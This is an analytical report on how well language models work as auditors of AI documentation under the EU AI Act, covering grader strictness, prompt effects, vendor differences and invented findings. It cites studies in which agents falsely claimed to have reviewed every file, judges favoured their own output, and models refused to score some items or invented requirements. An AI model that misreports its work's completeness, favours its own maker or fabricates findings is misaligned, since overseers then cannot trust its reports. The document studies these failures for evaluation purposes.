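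The formula has no term for how well a reviewer discriminates. A reviewer with erratic scores fits the statistical model poorly, so the analysis can flag inconsistency as well as severity. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* recommends the Rasch model for identifying and adjusting individual prompts or models, but warns that nearly deterministic raters fit it too closely. Many language models would be nearly deterministic at a temperature of zero.

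A single severity value can also hide differences between questions. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, placed nine language models on a scale built from human ratings of hateful comments. When they let severity vary across the ten questions about each comment, it differed significantly from the model's general level in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question. Relative to their general severity, the models were more likely to apply the overall label "hate speech" and generally less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence. An LLM auditor could likewise be strict in its overall verdict and lenient on one article.

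Sachdeva and Boudol found that severity also changed with question order. When they reversed the order, four models became significantly less likely to choose a more hateful rating. These were the four lowest-scoring of the nine models on a general capability index.

Removing severity also does not make models interchangeable with people. Cong and colleagues fitted separate Rasch models to ratings of news summaries by humans and by 17 open language models, then used the remaining errors to see which summaries each group found hard to rate. When they compared only the larger language models with only the expert raters, the two groups' estimates of summary quality had a rank correlation of 0.688, but their remaining errors had a rank correlation of only 0.092. The language models had particular trouble judging whether a summary was consistent with its source, the part of the task closest to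 checking a file against evidence. Correcting an LLM auditor for severity would not remove errors of this kind.

### Signed errors on AIReg-Bench

Marino and colleagues report each model's signed bias and mean absolute error on AIReg-Bench, a set of 120 excerpts that people with legal training scored under the EU AI Act. Together, these two figures let us calculate how many points each model gave above the experts' median scores and how many below. For example, o3 mini's absolute errors add up to 93 points and its net excess is 89, so it gave 91 points too many in total on some excerpts and 2 too few on others.

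| Model | Signed bias | Total points too high | Total points too low | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 mini | +0.742 | 91 | 2 | 0.798 |
| Grok 3 mini | +0.492 | 65 | 6 | 0.810 |
| GPT-4o | +0.458 | 61 | 6 | 0.842 |
| Gemma 3 | +0.258 | 57 | 26 | 0.757 |
| Grok 4 | +0.242 | 43 | 14 | 0.829 |
| GPT-5 | −0.067 | 23 | 31 | 0.838 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.108 | 31 | 44 | 0.825 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.150 | 27 | 45 | 0.779 |
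| o3 | −0.192 | 28 | 51 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.225 | 14 | 41 | 0.856 |

Of the ten models, o3 mini has the lowest weighted kappa, 0.624, compared with 0.772 for Claude Sonnet 4. But it ranks the excerpts about as well, with a rank correlation of 0.798 against Claude Sonnet 4's 0.779, so its low kappa doesn't come from being worse at telling which excerpts are better.

Weighted kappa can't exceed the ordinary correlation between two sets of scores, and it equals that correlation only when both sets have the same average and spread. If the rank correlation roughly matches the ordinary one, differences in average and spread lower o3 mini's kappa by about 0.17 and Claude Sonnet 4's by less than 0.01. Much of o3 mini's shortfall therefore comes from its scoring threshold.

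A firm could correct some of that, though probably not by subtracting 0.742 from every score. The model can't score an excerpt too high if the experts gave it a 5, so it overscores only weaker excerpts. When it did, the average error was 1.4 points. Requiring a 5 instead of a 4 to pass might work better, but Marino and colleagues didn't test this.

By contrast, o3 has a small bias but matches the experts exactly on only 38.3% of excerpts. It scored 49 excerpts too low and 25 too high, nearly always by a single point. Adding a constant to its scores would not correct errors in both directions, so they are mostly scatter. Some may come from o3 using the ends of the scale more than the experts did, which would fit how well it separated passes from fails.

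The stricter of the ten models are not consistently the more capable ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model closest to the experts overall, is also the strictest, but its bias of −0.225 is less than a quarter of a point. GPT-5 is almost as close to the experts overall, with a slightly smaller mean absolute error (0.450 against 0.458), and has almost no bias. The next two strictest models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, rank the excerpts worse than the lenient GPT-4o does.

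### Whether capability and strictness go together

Across all ten models, the correlation between signed bias and rank correlation is −0.20, which means that stricter models tended to rank the excerpts slightly better. But with only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.49, so the data are consistent with a strong link between strictness and capability, no link, or a moderate link in the opposite direction. A study would need nearly 200 models to detect a true correlation of −0.20 reliably. The ten models are also not fully independent, because several come from the same companies.

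The correlation is stronger (−0.56) with weighted kappa as the measure of capability, but this is misleading because kappa falls when a model's average score moves away from the experts'. The largest biases on this benchmark are all lenient, so leniency lowers kappa even in models that rank the excerpts well.

Other grading tasks don't show a general rule either. Sachdeva and Boudol found a correlation of 0.52 between severity and the capability index across 33 models. In their study, severity means being slow to call a comment hateful, so the more capable models tended to report fewer problems, which would count as leniency in an audit. All nine models in the main comparison flagged comments more readily than the median human rater.

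AIReg-Bench gives little support for one possible explanation of these results, that more capable models move closer to human judgement whether weaker ones are too strict or too lenient. The size of a model's bias, regardless of direction, has a correlation of only −0.12 with how well the model ranks the excerpts.

Strictness can also change with the material. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models grade one another on two benchmarks. On general conversation, Gemini 3 Flash received the highest average grade and was also the most lenient grader, giving an average of 9.0 out of 10 compared with 8.2 across all five graders. On simulated mental health support, it gave an average of 3.5 out of 5, slightly below the group's 3.6. Zhu and colleagues conclude that strictness doesn't track capability. Five models are too few to establish that in general, but Gemini's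 results show that a firm can't assume a grader that is lenient on one task will be lenient on the next.

In the same data, Qwen 2.5 7B graded general conversation with ordinary strictness but barely distinguished between the five models. Its average grade was 8.0, close to the group's, and its averages for the individual models all fell between 7.87 and 8.02. Claude Sonnet 4.6's averages for the same five ranged from 5.99 to 8.68. A buyer who checked only whether a grader was too harsh or too lenient might have preferred Qwen.

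Recent models can be nearly equal in accuracy and still make opposite kinds of mistakes. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) asked ten models to mark 600 answers to very hard questions, with the correct answers supplied. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3% across all prompts and settings. Two models with otherwise identical settings differed on average by 1.2 percentage points in accuracy but by 23.2 points in leniency, which they define as the share of a model's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer.

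On the 124 items where nearly all versions of the test agreed, every error by GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra was a wrongful rejection, while every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a wrongful acceptance. Both patterns are based on few errors. The researchers also settled most of the correct labels by a vote among the same ten models, so a mistake that all ten shared would not be counted as an error.

### What a harsher prompt changes

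A firm whose LLM auditor seems too lenient might tell it to be harsh. Marino and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o. Their standard prompt asked for "rigorous but fair" scores, and the alternative asked for critical, "harsh but fair" ones.

| | Standard prompt | Harsh prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Signed bias | +0.458 | +0.125 |
| Rank correlation | 0.842 | 0.791 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.775 | 0.722 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.558 | 0.642 |
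| Total points too high | 61 | 46 |
| Total points too low | 6 | 31 |

Both the rank-order measure and kappa fell under the harsh prompt. If the prompt had only moved the threshold, the order of the excerpts would have stayed nearly the same and kappa would probably have risen. Both fell because the prompt removed 15 points of excess but added 25 points of undue severity, as shown in the last two rows, which are again derived from the bias and the mean absolute error. Most of the improvement in bias came from new errors that offset old ones in the opposite direction.

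Subtracting a third of a point from each of GPT-4o's original scores would have reduced the bias by the same amount without changing their order. The experiment shows that a bias near zero is poor evidence that a prompt has made a model more accurate. It covers only one model and one harsh wording, so it doesn't prove that harsh prompts always do harm.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured thresholds and discrimination separately in a larger study, *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. They counted refusals of unsafe requests as hits and refusals of safe ones as false alarms. Because z is infinite for rates of exactly 0 or 1, they added half a case to each count and one case to each total. A firm whose auditor finds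 all ten planted gaps would need the same correction, which turns 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11.

The kind of prompt accounted for a partial share of 0.286 of the variation in threshold but only 0.080 of the variation in d′. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt was about refusing than when it was about answering. Making the instructions more explicit and adding a default action for uncertain cases lowered the average threshold from 0.506 to 0.363 but barely changed d′, which went from 2.36 to 2.41.

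Those averages imply that the models refused about 80% of unsafe requests instead of 75%, and about 5.8% of safe ones instead of 4.6%. The choice of model affected the results far more than the prompt did, with partial shares above 0.9 for both threshold and d′.

Refusing a dangerous request is a different task from finding a gap in a file, and the measurements have weaknesses. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the responses, and a human checker agreed with only 69% of the final labels in a sample of 105. Gupta and Tanwisuth also tested the three proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on at most 30 requests each because of the cost. Still, the main effect on thresholds had the same direction when they compared models on identical requests.

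Longer instructions had a similar effect in the study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff. Replacing a minimal prompt with one that included detailed rules and examples reduced leniency from 81.3% to 52.4%, with no clear gain in accuracy. A typical model made about 21 errors on the 600 answers. With the minimal prompt, it would have accepted about 17 wrong answers and rejected four right ones. With the detailed prompt, it would have accepted about 11 wrong answers and rejected 10 right ones. Adding detailed guidance to an auditor's prompt may therefore make it stricter without making it more accurate. However, detailed prompts did bring the models closer to human raters on the more subjective task of rating how toxic a sentence was.

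Defining the threshold in the rubric is a more direct way to move it. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) compared a strict rubric with a lenient one for four models that judge whether an AI agent behaved safely. Switching from the strict rubric to the lenient one changed between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts, depending on the model, and at least 99% of the changes were from unsafe to safe, as intended. Ambiguous cases changed more often than clear ones. A firm can evidently adjust strictness by stating how serious a problem must be before the model reports it, but the same wording will not move every model's threshold by the same amount.

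### Strictness among human experts

People also differ in strictness. The two AIReg-Bench annotators with biases of −0.917 and +0.600 were about 1.5 points apart on a five-point scale, while the strictest and most lenient of the ten models were just under one point apart. The comparison is rough because the models are compared with the median of three annotators' scores, and an annotator's own score helps determine that median. Still, replacing one of these lawyers with the other could change a firm's scores more than switching between any two of the models.

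These differences also limit what can be concluded from a model's signed bias, because the median depends on which annotators scored the excerpts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias of −0.225 shows that it is stricter than these annotators, but not whether it is stricter than the Act requires.

In the essay-marking study, Sunkavalli could not show that severity changed how the models compared as judges. Severity does change which files reach a fixed pass mark, so a firm that uses one has to decide whose strictness to adopt. If it adjusts its LLM auditor to match one lawyer's scores, it copies that lawyer's strictness along with any legal insight. A model that scored at the group's level would look 0.9 points too lenient next to the strictest annotator and 0.6 points too strict next to the most lenient, so the firm would correct it in opposite directions depending on which of them it had hired.

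## Whether models from different vendors judge differently

A firm that already buys its AI from OpenAI or Google will probably build its LLM auditor on that vendor's models. If it knew that one vendor's models were generally stricter than another's, it could allow for the difference. This would work only if a vendor's models were about equally strict and remained so when the material changed. The evidence on the EU AI Act doesn't support the first condition, and gradings from other fields only partly support the second.

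### Signed bias by maker

Marino and colleagues tested ten models from four companies on AIReg-Bench. The table groups the models' signed biases by company, with positive numbers indicating leniency.

| Maker | Models | Average bias | Most lenient | Strictest | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2 | +0.37 | Grok 3 mini, +0.492 | Grok 4, +0.242 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI | 4 | +0.24 | o3 mini, +0.742 | o3, −0.192 | 0.93 |
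| Google | 3 | −0.03 | Gemma 3, +0.258 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.225 | 0.48 |
| Anthropic | 1 | −0.15 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | – |

The highest and lowest vendor averages differ by 0.52 points, less than the 0.93-point range among OpenAI's four models. OpenAI's average of +0.24 describes none of its models well, and Anthropic's average comes from only one model.

The maker accounts for 29% of the variance among the ten models' biases, less than the 33% that randomly shuffled company names would account for on average. The benchmark therefore gives no evidence that strictness depends on the maker, though a sample of ten models could easily miss a modest effect.

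The pattern is clearer within each company. The most lenient models from OpenAI, xAI and Google are all small ones (o3 mini, Grok 3 mini and Gemma 3, respectively), and each also ranks the excerpts worst among its maker's models. A firm that switches to its vendor's cheapest model may therefore get a more lenient and less accurate reviewer. With only three companies, this could be a coincidence, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, another light model, was slightly strict.

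### Agreement between models

Marino and colleagues also calculated a kappa for each of the 45 pairs of models. The highest, 0.92, was between GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini, which come from different companies. The lowest, 0.45, was between o3 and o3 mini, which come from the same company. The average was 0.67 for the ten pairs from the same company and 0.72 for the 35 pairs from different companies.

Similar strictness predicts agreement between models much better than a shared vendor does. GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini come from different vendors but have almost the same bias, while o3 and o3 mini, both from OpenAI, differ by 0.93 points. Across all 45 pairs of models, the difference in bias has a correlation of −0.65 with kappa. Part of this correlation arises because kappa is itself sensitive to differences in strictness.

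The models that came closest to the experts also agreed closely with one another. For the best model from each company (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4), every pair had a kappa between 0.84 and 0.86. GPT-5 agreed less with OpenAI's other models, with kappas of 0.73 for GPT-4o, 0.70 for o3 and 0.55 for o3 mini. On this evidence, switching from GPT-5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro would change a firm's scores less than switching to o3 mini, another OpenAI model.

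The four models may agree because they are mostly right, or because they make some of the same mistakes. If they share mistakes, a second opinion from another vendor's model is less independent than it appears, which limits what a mixed panel can add.

### The same vendors on other grading tasks

The following studies show whether a vendor's models stay equally strict when the task changes, though none concerns compliance with a law.

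Three of the AIReg-Bench models also graded school science units in *Judging the Judges* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026). They rated 12 units on nine criteria, from 0 (no evidence of quality) to 3 (extensive evidence). The average rating was 2.96 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.81 from GPT-4o and 2.18 from Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini had been the strictest of the three on AIReg-Bench, with Claude close behind, but here it was the most lenient, averaging 0.77 points above Claude, about a quarter of the scale.

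Two science education experts then marked whether they accepted each score and each explanation. They accepted 37% of Claude's scores, compared with 84% of GPT-4o's and 87% of Gemini's, but they accepted 82% of Claude's explanations. Claude therefore seems more likely to have applied a strict threshold when scoring than to have failed to tell stronger units from weaker ones.

However, the design favoured generous models. He and colleagues deliberately chose units already recognised for their quality, so a model that gave every unit a 3 would probably have done well. The experts also reacted to the models' scores instead of giving their own first, which may have made them more likely to agree.

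Historians found a similar difference when they used models to sort archive material. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann (2026), in *HistoRAG*, had four models score 30 readers' letters to the German magazine *Der Spiegel* from 1 to 10. The score measured how much a letter revealed about hopes and fears about computers and automation. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek Reasoner both averaged a little over 4 and were never more than a point apart. Mistral Large never gave less than 5. It gave a 5 to a 1971 letter about Japanese economic competition even though it wrote that the letter had nothing to do with technology. The other three models gave that letter a 1 or a 2.

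Claude and Mistral scored only 27% of the letters within a point of each other, yet their scores had a correlation of 0.97. The two models would select very different letters under a rule such as "keep every letter that scores 7 or more", but nearly the same letters under "keep the top ten". Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann caution that the small sample contained clear cases at both ends of the scale, which makes a high correlation more likely.

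*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measured how far AI-written research reports overstate what their sources support. Three models scored 73 claims from 1 (a fair summary) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the highest scores, which here made it the harshest judge. It matched a human annotator's exact score on 19% of the claims, compared with 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 56% for GPT-5.

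Of these tasks, the closest to a governance review is scoring the instruction files that tell AI coding agents how to work on a software project and what they may do. In *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts*, Zietsman (2026) had three models score 34 such files. A file could earn up to one point for each of five features: a definition of success, criteria for judging the output, limits on what the agent may do, rules for different kinds of data and a final check.

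Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average total of 2.24 out of 5, OpenAI's gpt-5.4 gave 2.51 and Gemini gave 3.68. Zietsman treats a total of 4 or more as structurally complete and anything below 3 as incomplete. The median file scored 4.0 with Gemini and 2.5 with each of the other two, so a typical file could be rated complete or incomplete depending on the model. All three models rated the rules for data as the weakest feature. The study had no human scores, so it can't establish which model scored at the right level.

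*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compares the newest models in this group with a panel of 15 counselling experts. The four models and the experts rated 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. On a five-point scale, all four models scored overall quality higher than the panel did: Claude Opus 4.8 by 1.17 points, Claude Fable 5 by 1.37, GPT-5.5 by 1.53 and Gemini 3.5 Flash by 1.93. Gemini's average score was 4.88, which left little room to separate good sessions from poor ones.

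The two Anthropic models differed by only 0.20 points on overall quality but by more on some individual skills. On partnership (how well the counsellor worked with the client as an equal), Claude Opus 4.8 matched the panel almost exactly, while Claude Fable 5 rated it 0.37 points higher than the panel did.

| Task | Strictest | In between | Most lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act excerpts (best model per maker) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
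| School science units | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Historical letters | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mistral Large |
| Research claims | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
| Agent instruction files | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-5.4 | Gemini |
| Counselling sessions | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |

### What carries over between tasks

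Anthropic's models were the strictest, or roughly tied for strictest, on all five tasks outside the EU AI Act. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the most severe of the 12 models in Sunkavalli's essay-marking study. This pattern is more consistent than AIReg-Bench alone would suggest, and it may reflect how Anthropic trains its models. But most of these studies compared only three or four models, and a single version change can shift a model's strictness considerably. On the one task that resembles a compliance review under the AI Act, Claude Sonnet 4 gave scores only 0.15 points below the annotators' scores.

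Google's models vary in strictness from one study to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest of all ten models on AIReg-Bench and the most lenient of three on the school units. A firm that had read only the school study would have expected the model to accept weak documentation.

The gap between a model's scores and the experts' is even less consistent across fields. The strictest model was the closest to the expert panel on counselling but the furthest from the human raters on school units and research claims. A firm therefore can't take a correction from one field, such as adding half a point to Claude's scores, and apply it in another.

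Rankings are more stable across models. The four models in the historical study ranked the letters almost identically, and the three judges of research claims ranked the report-writing systems in the same order as the human annotator. A firm that uses its LLM auditor to decide which files to repair first can therefore change vendors with less risk than one with a fixed pass mark. It should still test the change, because closely matched files are harder to rank than the clear cases in some of these samples.

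A model's overall strictness can also hide differences between criteria. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored chatbots on six ways of supporting users' control over their own decisions. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting a user's unusual values without steering the user towards more conventional ones. The study measured how models answer users, not how they grade, but vendors' models could be similarly uneven as auditors, so it would make sense to compare them separately on each article of the Act.

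### Refusals to grade

Sometimes a model declines to give any score. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, a project that organises safety tests under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to score 12 of the sampled responses. Its comparison with human raters therefore covers only five of the 15 responses about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but all 25 responses about cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Luna scored every response in its own comparison with human raters.

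Claude agreed perfectly with the human raters on those five responses, but this is weak evidence because its ratings for the other ten are missing. A model that declines to rate the most alarming items can appear more accurate than it would be on the full set. Documentation for a hiring or credit-scoring tool is unlikely to cause such refusals. Refusals are more plausible when an audit covers a system that screens chemical orders or includes test results that quote dangerous requests.

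How a study scores refusals can change its ranking of models. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 23 models investigate ten hacked servers. Claude Opus 4.7 refused on every attempt to investigate one of them, which involved a worm that spread through software packages. The researchers averaged its results over the other nine, and its detection score was 79.0%, the highest of any model. Counting the refusal as zero would have lowered its score to 71.1% and put it in eighth place.

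Claude was the model being tested here, not the auditor, but the designer of an auditing tool must also decide how to handle a missing score. If the software treats it as zero, a system can fail because of its subject matter. If it leaves the requirement out of the average, the system can pass without anyone having assessed what may be its most dangerous part. It would be safer for the report to list the requirement as not assessed and for a person to review it.

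### Self-preference

An employer's hiring tool and the LLM auditor that reviews it may both run on GPT models. Self-preference, a model's tendency to give higher scores to its own output or that of its maker's other models, could then affect the review. The auditor might favour documentation drafted by a model from its own family, or a system that the documentation describes as built on its maker's technology.

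In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang had language models evaluate résumés and found that the major models favoured their own writing over human writing, with a bias of 67% to 82%. A provider that used a language model to write its technical documentation might therefore gain an advantage if the same model did the audit. But the study concerns résumés, and a model that prefers its own writing to a person's may not prefer its maker's products to a rival's.

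In SecRespond, the three judges, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, were also among the 23 models they graded. To reduce the effect of any one judge's bias, Wang and colleagues averaged the three judges' scores, so a judge that gave itself nine extra points would have raised its final score by only three. Gemini 3.1 Pro still had the second-lowest detection score and the lowest score for its plans to repair the damage. But the averages can't show whether any judge gave itself a higher score than the other two gave it.

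How much a judge can favour itself may depend on the form of the question. A judge in SecRespond worked through 280 specific checkpoints, such as whether a report had found a particular malicious file. Judging which applicant looks better leaves more room for a preference in style. Governance reviews include both fairly concrete questions, such as whether a system keeps logs, and much more open ones, such as whether human oversight is appropriate. Self-preference might be a greater risk on the open questions, though this is only a plausible guess.

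Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own output may be better than the alternatives. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* ranks AI companies on safety using judge models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and those two companies came first and second. That ranking could come from biased judges, or from fair judges if the two companies' models were the safest.

One solution is to check whether judges from different companies find the same score gap between the same two products, since comparing gaps removes the effect of each judge's general strictness. The data from Singha Roy and colleagues allow this comparison for OpenAI's Luna with web search and Google's Gemini Deep Research. A higher score means the product overstated its evidence more.

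| Judge | OpenAI's product | Google's product | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 1.96 | 2.71 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 1.71 | 3.04 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 2.33 | 3.83 | 1.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.88 | 4.42 | 1.54 |

The three models show no sign of favouring their own makers' products, though the comparison rests on only about 24 claims for each product. GPT-5 found the smallest gap of the three. If each model favoured its own maker, GPT-5 would have found the largest gap and Gemini the smallest, with Claude in between. Gemini was also almost as hard on Google's product as Claude was. All three models found a much wider gap than the human annotator did. Comparing AI judges only with one another would not reveal a preference they all share.

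The counselling study by Kiuchi and colleagues gives similar evidence. Either GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus played the counsellor in its sessions. Claude Fable 5 rated the counsellor's empathy significantly higher than the expert panel did in only one of the three sets of sessions, and the counsellor in that set was GPT-4 Turbo.

AIReg-Bench offers suggestive evidence, but not a proper test, of whether models favor text from their own vendor's models in governance reviews. An OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini, wrote all 120 excerpts. On average, OpenAI's four models scored them 0.24 points higher than the annotators did, and the other six models scored them 0.08 points higher. The difference comes entirely from o3 mini, without which the OpenAI average drops to 0.07, slightly below that of the other companies' models. A proper test would also need excerpts written by other vendors' models, to see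 whether OpenAI's models gave those lower scores.

Nobody seems to have published such a test on governance documentation, but a firm could run a small one. To test for a preference between suppliers, it would make two copies of a technical file that differ only in the company named as the supplier of the underlying model. Auditor models from both companies would then score each copy several times, since ordinary variation between runs could otherwise look like favouritism. To test for a preference in writing style, the firm would have each company's model draft the documentation from the same list of facts, and check that no draft had added or dropped any. Either test would show self-preference if each auditor gave relatively higher scores to the version linked to its own maker.

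## Invented findings and missed problems

Each finding in a review is a factual claim about the governance framework, the documents or both. That claim can be false even when the score attached to it is close to an expert's.

### Four kinds of error

In the invented examples below, an LLM auditor reviews the technical documentation of a hiring tool against the EU AI Act.

| Error | What the review reports | What is true |
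|---|---|---|
| Invented requirement | The Act requires an outside firm to audit the tool every year | The Act contains no such duty for hiring tools |
| Invented evidence | Section 4 describes a bias test on 12,000 applicants | Section 4 describes a test that the provider plans to run |
| False claim of absence | Nobody has the authority to overrule a ranking | An annex gives that authority to the head of recruitment |
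| Missed gap | Data governance meets Article 10 | The file never explains where the training data came from |

A model hallucinates a finding when it invents a requirement that is not in the framework or evidence that is not in the documents. The firm is more likely to notice an error when the review wrongly reports a problem, because whoever has to fix it may discover that nothing is wrong. Invented evidence and missed gaps usually lead to a pass, so nobody has a reason to look again.

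*How Auditors Are Tackling AI in Life Sciences* (2026), a blog post by Saram Consulting, which sells AI tools to the industry, reports that medicines regulators have already seen AI both invent requirements and miss real ones. The UK regulator received AI-written inspection responses that cited non-existent regulations. One response ran to 90 pages and took more than 20 hours to review instead of about four. The US regulator warned a company that had never validated its manufacturing process. In its defence, the company said its AI agent had not identified the requirement.

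### How the errors arise

An LLM auditor can judge only the text that the software gives it. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at Austria's Erste Bank in which Claude Opus 4.8 compares corporate loan applications with the bank's lending policy. The model marked one application as non-compliant because a required analysis of industry risk was absent. This finding was correct for the documents the model had received, but it had not received the full set.

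Too much text can also mislead a model. In another loan application, the checker did not notice that the covenants, the conditions a borrower must meet, were missing. The application ended with a list of covenants from a previous loan, and the model could not tell which loan they belonged to. A technical file that still contains pages about an earlier version of a system could cause the same mistake.

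A requirement can also be lost before the review starts. Voboril's software first has the model extract rules from the 90 paragraphs of the policy, and the checker can't report a breach of a rule that the model left out. In five attempts, the model extracted between 34 and 36 rules each time, and 33 of the 37 distinct rules appeared in all five. Those 33 included all 16 that an expert considered critical.

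A model with outdated knowledge of the law can report violations of requirements that no longer apply. For example, a model trained on the AI Act as it stood before July 2026 may report that a hiring tool has missed the old deadline of 2 August 2026. Anyone who checks that finding against an old copy of the Act will think it is right.

Long files cause errors even when the model has room for all of the text. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models as agents that chose which files to open. They reviewed sets of files in five scenarios, including a security audit and a check of whether a payments service was ready for release. In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent did not look at every file, even though seeing a single line unique to a file counted as covering it. Claude Fable 5, the most thorough model, covered every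 file in only 47 of 100 runs.

In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the agent's final response either claimed a full review or did not disclose that the review was incomplete. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file. When Smyth and colleagues told agents to delegate parts of the work to other agents, coverage improved, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. An auditing tool that puts the whole file into the prompt does not rely on the model to open it, though the model may still overlook a passage.

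The prompt can also push a model to report faults that do not exist. If the prompt asks for ten problems and the file has four, the model must either return fewer than ten or invent six. Bhaladhare's audit agent has a mild version of this flaw because it must always name a gap.

No study appears to have measured the effect of such quotas on governance reviews. The nearest evidence is in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, where Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short programs did what a written description required. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of one set of correct programs when it had to answer only yes or no, 58.5% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73.2% when it also had to correct any program it rejected.

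Part of GPT-4o's rise in false rejections reflects a stricter threshold, because it also stopped accepting the few faulty programs it had let through. The effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose false rejections rose from 26.2% to 36.0%. All five models date from 2025 or earlier. In 589 of 4,190 false rejections (14.1%), the main reason in the model's explanation was a requirement that the description did not contain.

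### "Not shown" and "not done"

If the hiring tool's file doesn't mention testing for age bias, the provider may not have run a test, or may have run one without recording it. The more often providers record the tests they run, the more strongly a missing record suggests that no test was run.

If half of all providers run such a test and 90% of those record it, 55 files in 100 will not mention a test, and in 50 of those 55 (91%) the provider did not run one. If only 40% of the providers that test record it, 80 files will not mention a test, and in 50 of those 80 (63%) the provider did not run one. A short form, such as PASTA's model card, is probably closer to the second case. In either case, a missing record does not prove that the provider ran no test.

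"Not shown" is still a real finding, because Article 11 requires documentation that demonstrates compliance. A file that doesn't mention the test may breach that requirement whether or not the provider ran it, but the remedy depends on whether it did. A provider that ran the test needs to add a few paragraphs, while one that didn't has to run it and may discover that the tool is biased.

A reviewer needs a separate verdict for missing information to distinguish it from non-compliance. Voboril's checker answered "missing information" in 25 of 396 checks, mostly because the policy or application referred to documents the checker could not open. But it marked the missing analysis of industry risk "non-compliant", so offering the verdict does not guarantee that the model will use it consistently.

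### The EU AI Act Q&A Challenge

Models with good knowledge of the law should produce fewer invented requirements. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* describes the 2026 EU AI Act Q&A Challenge, which tested that knowledge with 110 open questions written and reviewed by experts. Each question came with up to five points that a correct answer must contain and, in most cases, the articles or annexes it should cite.

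Four companies and a university laboratory entered purpose-built assistants. The organisers compared them with three general baselines: GPT-5.5 with web search, GPT-5.5 with five excerpts retrieved from the Act, and an unnamed model with built-in search. In the first round, each system simply answered the question. In the second, the question followed a longer conversation, and the user then objected that the answer might contain hallucinations and asked again. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers and the percentage of expected references that the system cited to the right paragraph.

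| System | Correct answers, round 1 | Correct answers, round 2 | References, round 1 | References, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI (purpose-built) | 90.3 | 87.0 | 95.7 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5.5 with excerpts | 89.4 | 89.1 | 90.5 | 90.3 |
| Pharos Labs (purpose-built) | 89.1 | 86.4 | 93.9 | 95.4 |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1 | 84.8 | 89.7 | 82.3 |
| Antifragile AI (purpose-built) | 81.2 | 80.0 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
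| Anonymous 1 (purpose-built) | 80.6 | 85.2 | 67.7 | 61.6 |
| Model with built-in search | 70.9 | 76.7 | 53.6 | 58.4 |
| Anonymous 2 (purpose-built) | 62.7 | 61.8 | 66.0 | 51.3 |

Ansvar AI and Pharos Labs beat all the baselines on the overall score, which rewards short answers, few unnecessary references, speed and tone as well as correctness. On correct answers alone, they were level with GPT-5.5 with excerpts in the first round and slightly behind it in the second. Their advantage was in citing the right paragraph and leaving out irrelevant ones. The other three purpose-built assistants gave fewer correct answers than either version of GPT-5.5 in the first round. A firm therefore can't assume that a specialist tool will answer questions about the Act more correctly than a general model that has the text.

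The challenge did not measure groundedness, which is how far the text a system retrieved supports its answer. The organisers left it out because contestants would have had to disclose what their systems retrieved, which many treat as a trade secret. The reference scores are only a partial substitute. Across individual responses, the correlation between correct answers and correct references was 0.18.

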